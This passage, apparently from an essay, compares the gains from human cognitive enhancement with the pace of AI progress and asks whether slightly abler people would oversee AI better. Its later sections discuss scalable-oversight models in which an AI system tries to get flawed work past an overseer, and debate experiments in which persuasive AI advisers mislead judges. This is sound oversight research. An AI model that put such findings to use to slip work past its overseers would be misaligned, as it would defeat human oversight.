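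In both the chess and knapsack trials, stimulants made people work on a problem for longer. This may have helped a little in chess when players had enough time, but it didn't help with the knapsack problem. A drug that reliably made people persist could still be valuable to a researcher whose main difficulty is getting started in the morning, but neither trial tested that.

### Why the best performers may gain least

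A drug's average effect may differ from its effect on the people one most wants to help. In the knapsack trial, people who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, and people who were below average on placebo tended to rise above it. Luck alone can't explain this, because people who were just lucky on placebo would fall back towards the average, not past it.

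One explanation is that the brain works best with a moderate amount of dopamine. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 overview, explains that too little makes it hard to focus and too much can make people impulsive. If so, a stimulant would help someone who starts with too little dopamine and harm someone who is already near the best level. This would also explain why the drugs do more for people with ADHD, who have consistently low dopamine levels according to Roberts and colleagues. Another explanation is that someone who already gets nearly everything right on a test has little room to improve.

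The evidence for this pattern is still weak. The knapsack trial had only 40 participants. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other, the opposite of what reliable individual estimates would be expected to show. The chess players are a partial counterexample, since the researchers had expected no benefit in people already performing at a high level. But a man with an IQ of 127 and a rating of 1700 is clever but far from the top of the game, so he still has plenty of room to improve.

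People who work on AI alignment are a highly selected group. If the pattern holds for them, their average gains would be smaller than 0.12 and 0.21 SDs, and some would do worse on the drugs than without them.

### What a year of education adds

Education has much stronger evidence behind it, and its effects last longer. People with more schooling have higher IQs, but much of this is because clever children stay in school. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people, using only studies that had a way to separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier intelligence.

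Some of these studies used changes in schooling laws. In the 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men who had to stay in school with similar men elsewhere who could leave, using the tests they all took when they entered military service. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of school. The average across all studies of this kind was 2.1 points.

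In other studies, which tested people before and after they finished their education, those who stayed longer gained 1.2 points more for each extra year. The largest estimate, 5.2 points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob urge caution about that figure because nobody had checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood.

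For adults, the most relevant number is 1.2, which comes largely from differences in higher education. It may be too high, because the first test is an imperfect measure of ability. Some people score below their true level on it, go on to university because they are clever, and score higher the next time. The comparison then counts ability they already had as an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* found that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once one allows for this.

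We also can't simply multiply the gain from one year of schooling by the number of years. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study that tested whether the gains add up from year to year, and they expect them to level off eventually. But the gains last. In the studies that tested people twice, the benefit of an extra year was about 2.2 points at age 18 and 0.5 points at 83, and in the studies of changes in the law, it didn't fade detectably.

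Researchers also disagree about what these points represent. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this shared ability general intelligence, or g. A year of school could raise g, or it could teach vocabulary, arithmetic and test-taking, which would raise scores without making anyone better at unfamiliar problems. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't settle this because nearly all their studies looked at specific tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* addressed the question directly, using Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at 70. Education was associated with better scores on particular skills, and these gains did not come from higher g.

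One study of elderly Scots isn't conclusive, and schooling could plausibly have broader effects. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a 2020 review, suggests that knowledge can improve people's strategies for reasoning and remembering, and that years of mental effort might change the brain. But nobody has shown that the IQ points people gain from education improve their work in the way a naturally higher IQ predicts, so it would be rash to treat them as equal to the points embryo selection is supposed to provide.

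### Brain training and the problem of transfer

If schooling raises intelligence as a side effect, a programme designed to raise it might do so faster. The best-known attempts train working memory, which people use to hold information in mind while they do something with it. In a typical exercise, the n-back, a person watches a series of letters or positions and says whether each one matches the one shown two steps earlier, then three, and so on.

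People who practise the n-back get much better at it, but this is useful only if the improvement transfers to other tasks. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) defines near transfer as improvement at something closely related to what people practised, as when training on the 2-back helps with the 3-back, and far transfer as improvement at something only loosely related, such as an IQ test. Companies that sell brain training need far transfer, and so does anyone who hopes to use training to produce better scientists.

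Gobet and Sala analyzed 14 earlier meta-analyses, with almost 22,000 participants in total, covering working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Training improved performance on tasks similar to the ones practiced (near transfer). Before any corrections, it also improved performance on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) by 0.12 SDs, or about 2 IQ points.

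Even that seems to be an illusion. Many of the experiments compared trained people with people who did nothing, and anyone who has spent weeks on a brain-training course may try harder on the final test. When Gobet and Sala used only experiments that gave the comparison group another activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect was zero for every kind of training and every age group they looked at.

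In 2019, 48 researchers disputed this, arguing that each type of training is different, so the failure of one is little evidence against the others. Gobet and Sala reply that if some programmes worked and others didn't, the results should vary by more than chance, and they don't. Their reply seems right for the programmes tested so far, though it doesn't rule out a better one. In a more recent trial, *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults*, young adults did twelve sessions of working-memory training and improved on the exercise they had practised, but not even on closely related ones.

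### An hour of training for forecasters

Training works much better when people practise the very skill they want to improve. The best example for judgement comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of political and economic events, such as a particular leader leaving office by a certain date.

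The researchers randomly assigned some of the volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. It taught them, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates instead of trusting one. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over the four years of tournaments.

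They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives a 70 percent chance to an event that then occurs, the error is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. Reducing that by a tenth gives 0.081, which corresponds to a forecast of 71.5 percent. The improvement is barely noticeable in any one forecast, but it is large for an hour's teaching, and the volunteers achieved it on real questions whose answers nobody knew yet.

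Cognitive ability and practice also made people more accurate, largely independently of the training. This suggests that the course helped clever volunteers as well as average ones, unlike the drugs in the knapsack trial. Forecasters can also improve without becoming more intelligent. Mellers and colleagues had reported in 2014 that forecasters did better when they worked in teams, and that grouping the best ones together helped further.

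A sceptic could apply the same test here as to brain training, since the main comparison was with people who took no course. Some of the benefit may have come from trained volunteers taking the task more seriously. That matters less here because the researchers measured forecasting itself, the skill they wanted to improve, and more accurate forecasts count as an improvement even if they come from extra effort.

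### How the methods compare

The table puts the effects side by side. Only the education studies put their results on an IQ scale.

| Method | Average gain | What improves | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, rested adults | 0.12 SD | Laboratory tests, mainly updating | Hours |
| Methylphenidate, rested adults | 0.21 SD | Laboratory tests, mainly recall and attention | Hours |
| Stimulants in chess | 0 to about 35 Elo points | Results against a matched program | Hours |
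| One more year of education | 1 to 2 IQ points (about 0.1 SD) | Many kinds of mental test | Decades, perhaps fading |
| Brain training | 0 to 0.12 SD | Tests unlike the training | No reliable gain to last |
| One hour of forecasting training | 6 to 11 percent better accuracy | Political and economic forecasts | At least the length of a tournament |

Nobody knows how far these gains add up. Gilleen and colleagues reported in 2014 that healthy volunteers learned better when they combined modafinil with cognitive training, but this doesn't show that other methods can be combined in the same way. On the optimistic assumption that all the gains add, someone who took methylphenidate and had four more years of education at 1.2 points a year would gain about 8 IQ points, roughly what a couple could expect from choosing the best of ten embryos. Three of those points would come from the drug and wear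 off by evening. The rest would take four years of education, which most AI researchers have already had.

Nothing now available to healthy adults comes close to raising their general ability above the human range, and most of what is available would barely raise it. The first premise of the all-or-nothing argument therefore holds for adults at least as well as for embryos.

Training can raise specific skills much more than general ability. Performance on any task depends partly on general ability and partly on knowledge and habits that are mostly specific to that task, and practice builds that knowledge and those habits. If someone takes ten different tests and trains until they are a full SD better at one of them, their average across the ten rises by only a tenth of an SD. To raise the average by a full SD, they would have to improve that much on all ten, including tests they have never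 practised. A beginner who works up to a chess rating of 1700 gains far more than the 35 points that the drugs may have given Franke's players, but probably becomes no better at anything else.

So an organisation that wants its staff to do one job better should usually train them for that job rather than try to make them cleverer. This requires someone who knows what doing the job well involves, and a way for trainees to find out when they are wrong. The forecasters had both, because every question in the tournament eventually had an answer.

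## How the human range compares with the size and pace of AI progress

The second premise of the all-or-nothing argument is that AI is, or soon will be, far above the human range, and that it improves more in a year than enhancement improves people. How much this matters depends partly on how wide the human range is. If AI can go from the level of an ordinary person to that of a genius in a few weeks, the range is tiny and a gain of 7 IQ points is only a small part of it, but if that progress takes decades, such a gain could stay useful for years.

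### Two pictures of the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow, a view Scott Alexander explains in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. On a scale of intelligence, Yudkowsky would put an ordinary person and Einstein almost on top of each other, whereas most people would space a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein about evenly. Einstein and the ordinary person have about the same number of neurons and share nearly all of their evolutionary history, while the mouse and the chimpanzee differ greatly in both. On this view, an AI that needed ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might get from an ordinary person to Einstein in a day.

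If so, the second premise is nearly true by default, because any enhancement within the human range gives people a gain in ability that AI will make almost at once.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which collects evidence about the pace of AI progress, studied games and found the opposite. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program had a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time. Crossing the human range took about 49 years. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but winning one match doesn't prove that it deserved a higher rating. The starting point is uncertain because it comes from a graph in a book that gives no source, but moving it by five or ten years would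 still leave a crossing of about four decades.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987 and passed the best human in 2017. Backgammon took about two decades. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) finds that the few fast crossings are mostly in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

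The chess figures also show that programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best humans. Programs gained about 43 Elo points a year as they rose from 800 to 2902. From 2006 to July 2020, the best rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year.

Go fits Yudkowsky's picture better near the top of the human range. In 1997, the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed a version that won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 360 points in five months. So AI can cross the top of the human range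 quickly even if the whole range is wide, and most AI researchers are in that top part.

### Why the crossing took so long

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and then found Grace's data convincing too, so he looked for explanations that would fit both.

The explanation Alexander takes from Grace is about harmful mutations. Every generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes them only slowly, so people differ in how many small faults their brains have. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. People could therefore differ greatly even if their brains all have the same basic design. Alexander objects that this explains why people differ, but not why the differences should look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

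Another possibility is that human brains are bad at chess because they evolved for other things. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second. If people play chess in a similarly indirect way, the worst players may be about as bad as anyone can be, while the best have found how to use much more of their brains' power. But driving relies on seeing and steering, which brains did evolve for, and when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

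An AI could also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which could keep its overall performance within the human range for years. Alexander thinks this is partly true, but is surprised that the average would fall within the human range so often.

Alternatively, the human range may really be enormous. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. In one sample of 46 men, brain size ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he notes that this gap is about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. Brain size is a weak guide to intelligence, and Alexander finds it hard to believe that the human range is so large, but he has no good argument against it.

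Another, more mundane explanation is that chess programs searched through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with every extra move they look ahead. Exponentially faster computers could therefore look only a few moves further each decade. In a 2015 essay, Grace estimated that doubling the hardware added just 30 to 60 Elo points.

The same essay makes a very rough estimate for brains. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so a brain twice the usual size would be about 7 standard deviations above average. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about a third, so that would correspond to about 2 standard deviations of intelligence. A book on chess talent equates this with 300 Elo points, a figure Grace calls unjustified. Nobody has a brain twice the usual size, so this is an extrapolation from an extrapolation. But if AI that learns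 more as people do also gains more from extra hardware, it could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did. The game histories are good evidence that AI need not cross the range quickly, but fairly weak evidence about how fast today's systems will cross it.

### The trained range and the untrained range

Yudkowsky and Grace are partly talking about different ranges. The chess range runs from a beginner rated 800 to Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. Most of that gap comes from practice, since Carlsen was once a beginner with much the same brain. Yudkowsky's claim is about brains, so the relevant comparison is between people with the same training.

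The chess estimate that Grace quotes suggests how much narrower that range might be. If 2 standard deviations of intelligence correspond to 300 points, someone 3 standard deviations above the average would be about 450 points stronger than an average person with the same training, which is about a fifth of the distance from the beginner to Carlsen. Chess programs improved by 43 points a year, so they took 49 years to cover the whole distance but would have covered this part in about 10.

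Both pictures could therefore be right. People's brains may be quite similar, while their performance varies hugely because some have studied for 20 years and others for a week. The narrower range usually matters more for enhancement. Embryo selection raises aptitude, but the child still has to study. Training can move a beginner across the wide range, but people who work on AI have already crossed most of it.

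### How fast AI is moving now

The best-known measure of current progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

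At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year:

growth in a year = 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also couldn't rule out that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

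Another problem is that doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily outside that range, so the problem matters less for horizons of a day or more.

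Other measures also show fast progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined four measures in April, including the group's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four. The likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train a model on the results. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

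### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these trends could get steeper if AI helps build better AI. METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether this is already happening. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at test results for released and unreleased models, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

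The evidence that outsiders can check doesn't fully support that conclusion. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, believes the acceleration is real but accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. Readers have to take the researchers' word for much of it, though the researchers had little reason to exaggerate and, according to Mowshowitz, hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

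In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. Cotra estimates that if computing power grows at the old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's guess to about 10 times.

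Cotra says the true number could be much higher or lower, but Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times faster. If either figure is close, AI has already sped up these researchers far more than any drug, course or genetic test could.

### Where AI is still behind

Progress is much less impressive on tasks without a clear right answer. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble alignment research more than most programming does, since much of that research is working out what to test for and which arguments to believe.

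The results inside AI companies are uneven too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model.

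*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's kind of test badly overstates what AI can do at work. Extending the METR trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's own estimate was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. When he compares estimates for the same models, they still differ by a factor of 33. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

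Some of that gap may come from the choice of tasks. Researchers don't give an agent a random sample of their work, and some of the tasks they choose may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. METR (2026) noted in January that all its own tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with other people. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean a model could replace an employee for three days.

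These uneven results support Alexander's idea that a machine can be superhuman at some parts of a job and subhuman at others. The first half of the second premise, that AI is far above the human range, is therefore true of chess but, for now, false of judging a philosophical argument. It would be risky to assume this limit will last, since within six months Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating Lee Sedol.

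### If everyone worked 20 percent faster

The time horizon makes one comparison with enhancement fairly easy. Suppose a treatment made people 20 percent faster at every task, which is more than any method in the earlier sections has been shown to do. A task that takes a skilled person 6 hours would then take 5. The AI models would solve the same tasks as before, but their horizons, measured by how long those tasks take the faster people, would shrink by a factor of 1.2, so a horizon of 27 hours would become 22.5.

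If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the time it takes to grow back is:

months = 3.6 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 0.95

The gain on AI would last about four weeks, or a little over three months if METR's trend is too steep and horizons double only once a year. At the current rate, people would have to become ten times faster every year to keep horizons from growing.

After four weeks, the people still get through six days' work in five, and if that work is worth doing, it is worth doing whether or not AI has improved in the meantime. They lose only their improved position relative to AI, which matters a lot if they are competing with it.

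A gain of 20 percent is also small beside what people get from a better AI model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but if the result is typical, switching to the newer model speeds people up about four times as much as the imaginary treatment would.

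Even a true 20 percent gain in working speed might not make research 20 percent faster. In Cotra's simple model, discoveries depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If researchers worked 20 percent faster with the same computing power, they would make discoveries only about 10 percent faster, since the square root of 1.2 is about 1.095.

### If a champion gained 50 Elo points

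In chess, people have already fallen far behind AI. If a treatment added 50 points to the rating of a player at Carlsen's peak of 2882, that would be an excellent result, somewhat more than stimulants seemed to add in the chess trial even after the researchers excluded games lost on time.

Finding the right rating for the opponent is harder. AI Impacts took the figure of 3558 for July 2020 from a Swedish list of chess programs. Programs have improved since then, so suppose that the best one now has a rating of 3650. The champion is 768 points behind it, and the treatment reduces the gap to 718:

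before: 1 / (1 + 10^(768/400)) ≈ 0.012

after: 1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

In a hundred games, the champion would score about 1.6 points instead of 1.2. The table shows how much depends on the opponent.

| Opponent | Gap before | Expected score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal human player | 0 | 50% | 57% |
| A program 560 points ahead (Wessendorf's figure) | 560 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
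| The best program in July 2020 | 676 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| A program with a rating of 3650 | 768 | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The treatment multiplies the champion's odds by 1.33 in every row. This would be enough to win a lot of tournaments against other champions, but the champion's odds against the program are so low that raising them by a third adds very little.

These percentages are approximate. Human ratings come from games between humans, and program ratings come almost entirely from games between programs, so the two scales are separate and nobody knows exactly how far apart they are. The formula may also be inaccurate for very large gaps, since the best players hardly ever play rated games against the best programs. But a realistic correction wouldn't change the conclusion. Even if the true gap were 300 points smaller than 768, the champion's expected score would rise only from about 6 percent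 to about 8 percent.

### Why IQ points do not convert into months of AI progress

Nobody can calculate how many months of AI progress would equal a gain of 7 IQ points, and the comparisons with time horizons and chess ratings don't provide an answer, even together.

Estimates of how much AI progress a human gain equals vary widely by task. A 20 percent gain in speed equals about a month of progress on METR's tasks. A gain of 50 Elo points equals about a year of progress in chess programs, at their pace between 2006 and 2020, but only about three weeks in Go, at AlphaGo's pace in 2017. A single estimate for all mental work is unlikely when the estimates for two board games, using the same kind of rating scale, differ by a factor of about 17.

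The scales are also the wrong kind for measuring gaps in ability. An IQ is only a rank, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. When Epoch AI built a second index from mathematics tests, it set Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 to match its main index, and any other pair of numbers would have worked as well. A point on either index therefore has no relation to an IQ point, even though the scores look like IQs.

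The biggest obstacle to this comparison is that AI abilities don't rise together as human ones do. A model can have a 27-hour time horizon on software tasks but fail to design one useful test or to score philosophical arguments as well as people do. A month of AI progress may equal a huge gain in human programming ability but no gain in the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

One can still compare people and AI on a single task if that task has its own measure. On software tasks with checkable answers, AI improves far more in a year than any available enhancement improves people. This would be true even if METR's estimated doubling time were wrong by a factor of three, because the length of the tasks AI can complete would still more than double every year, and no drug or course makes people twice as fast at everything. People are still ahead at designing tests and judging arguments,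 but no measure of these skills is good enough to give a rate of improvement.

Embryo selection would improve human ability far more slowly than AI improves, even where AI progress has been slowest. Choosing the best of ten embryos would add 7.3 IQ points, which would raise the child's eventual chess rating by about 73 Elo points, based on the rough estimate that 2 standard deviations of intelligence are worth 300. In the 20 years the child takes to grow up, chess programs improving at the old pace of about 45 points a year would gain about 900.

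## Whether slightly abler people would oversee AI better

Someone who oversees an AI system has to notice when its work is wrong or unacceptable, which can take much less ability than doing the work. So even if AI improves much faster than people do, modest enhancement might still help overseers. Whether it does depends on how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows, and on how much of that loss a slightly abler overseer could recover.

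### How success depends on the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get something past the overseer. Each player has a rating for skill at this game, and the Elo formula, also used in chess, converts the gap between the two ratings into the overseer's chance of winning.

Suppose some treatment or course adds 50 points to the overseer's rating.

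| System's lead over the overseer | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| −400 (overseer far ahead) | 91% | 93% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% |
| 200 | 24% | 30% |
| 400 | 9% | 12% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Modest gains in an overseer's ability help most while AI is close to human level. When the two are evenly matched, an overseer with such a gain stops about 7 more attempts in every hundred. When the AI is 400 points ahead, the overseer stops fewer than 3 more, and 88 still get through. At 800 points, the gain makes almost no difference.

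These ratings measure skill at one kind of oversight, which is different from general ability. Engels and colleagues assume a simple link between the two. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless at the task and a little more ability doesn't help, like a toddler playing chess. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line:

task rating = lowest rating + α × (general ability − threshold)

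Eventually the line goes flat again, because nobody can get better at noughts and crosses once they play it perfectly. The slope, α, is how many points of task skill each extra point of general ability adds. If α is 0.5, an overseer needs 100 extra points of general ability to gain 50 points at the task.

The researchers checked this shape with a counting game in which players take turns raising a number by one to four, and the first to reach 21 wins. They asked AI models to write programs that played it. The weakest models all wrote about equally bad programs. Above that level, better models wrote steadily better programs, until the best models found the winning strategy and performance levelled off.

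The flat part at the bottom resembles tsvibt's argument that alignment may require more ability than anyone now has. But the model has a separate threshold for each task, so people could be very poor at judging one kind of AI output and quite good at judging another.

In this model, the overseer has an advantage when a task is easier to check than to do. If checking is 300 points easier than getting an error past the checker, a person can be well behind the system in general ability and still have an even chance of succeeding. The third premise of the all-or-nothing argument, that enhancement helps only so far as it closes the gap between people and AI, is then partly right. Success does depend on a gap, but the gap is in skill at overseeing a particular kind of work, and training could narrow it without making anyone more intelligent.

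### When the judge is another AI model

Engels and colleagues also applied the model to debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who may know less than either decides which is right. The judges in their study were also AI models. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, abler judges did better, but abler debaters had about the same ratings as less able ones. The researchers had expected the second result because debaters argue against each other, so it isn't evidence that an able debater would fail to mislead anyone if it had no opponent.

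Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, the judge's ability made little difference. The researchers had to measure general ability using public ratings of chatbots, which partly reflect what users like. The gap in ability between the best and worst judges was also far larger than any drug or course could produce in a person.

Debate also has a different floor from the one in the table, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a gap of 400 in general ability, a chain of AI overseers, each checking a slightly stronger one, would succeed in debate 51.7 percent of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

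### People who judged debates

Supporters of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a person who couldn't find the answer alone might still recognise it after hearing both sides.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, who served as both debaters and judges. The judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read, and the debaters could show them short quotations. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than the single adviser (78 percent against 80), partly because GPT-4 was bad at finding useful evidence and at lying.

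Newer models argue well enough for debate to help. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, and sceptics and non-sceptics improved by about the same amount. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

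When judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent still had the right answer at the end. The adviser, GPT-4o, had this effect even though it is far behind today's models.

The largest and most recent of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected decisions from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no reliable difference.

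Groups did better. When the researchers combined the votes of several judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

Debate clearly makes checking easier, but it is still far from reliable oversight. After hearing both sides, Carro's individual judges were wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. We can't tell from this average whether these judges were on the rising part of the curve, where a little more ability would help, or mostly near the bottom and guessing.

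Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. That side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they improved even though they were probably furthest behind the debaters.

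### Whether abler people judged better

None of these experiments made anyone more able and then measured their judgement, so the evidence that ability helps human overseers is indirect.

Michael and colleagues found large differences between their judges. The best two judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 percent of the time. Some of this is luck. A judge whose true accuracy is 84 percent has about a 4 percent chance of getting 18 out of 18 debates right, so with up to 19 judges, one such perfect record would not be surprising.

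Working memory may explain some of the rest. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a study of how people use unreliable computer advice, cites earlier work in which people with better working memory used automation more effectively in a simulated air-defence task. That task is closer to real oversight than an IQ test is, and the result fits the forecasting tournaments, where cognitive ability also correlated with accuracy. But comparing people who already differ doesn't show what would happen if a drug or a course improved someone's working memory. The research on transfer found that working-memory training mostly improves performance on the training exercise.

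The judges' mistakes suggest that care mattered at least as much as cleverness. When Michael and colleagues went through the debates that judges got wrong, they found that in 38 percent the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 33 percent, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody had a chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. (A single mistake could have several causes, and in 46 percent the honest debater had also failed to use important evidence.)

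The researchers suggest making judges wait for one more round. If this rule had prevented every mistake caused by stopping early, accuracy would have risen from 84 to about 89 percent. That is optimistic, because some judges would have got the answer wrong anyway. The researchers thought accuracy could reach at most about 92.5 percent, because some questions were flawed. The rule could therefore have closed more than half of the gap without anyone becoming cleverer.

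### What practice did for fact-checkers

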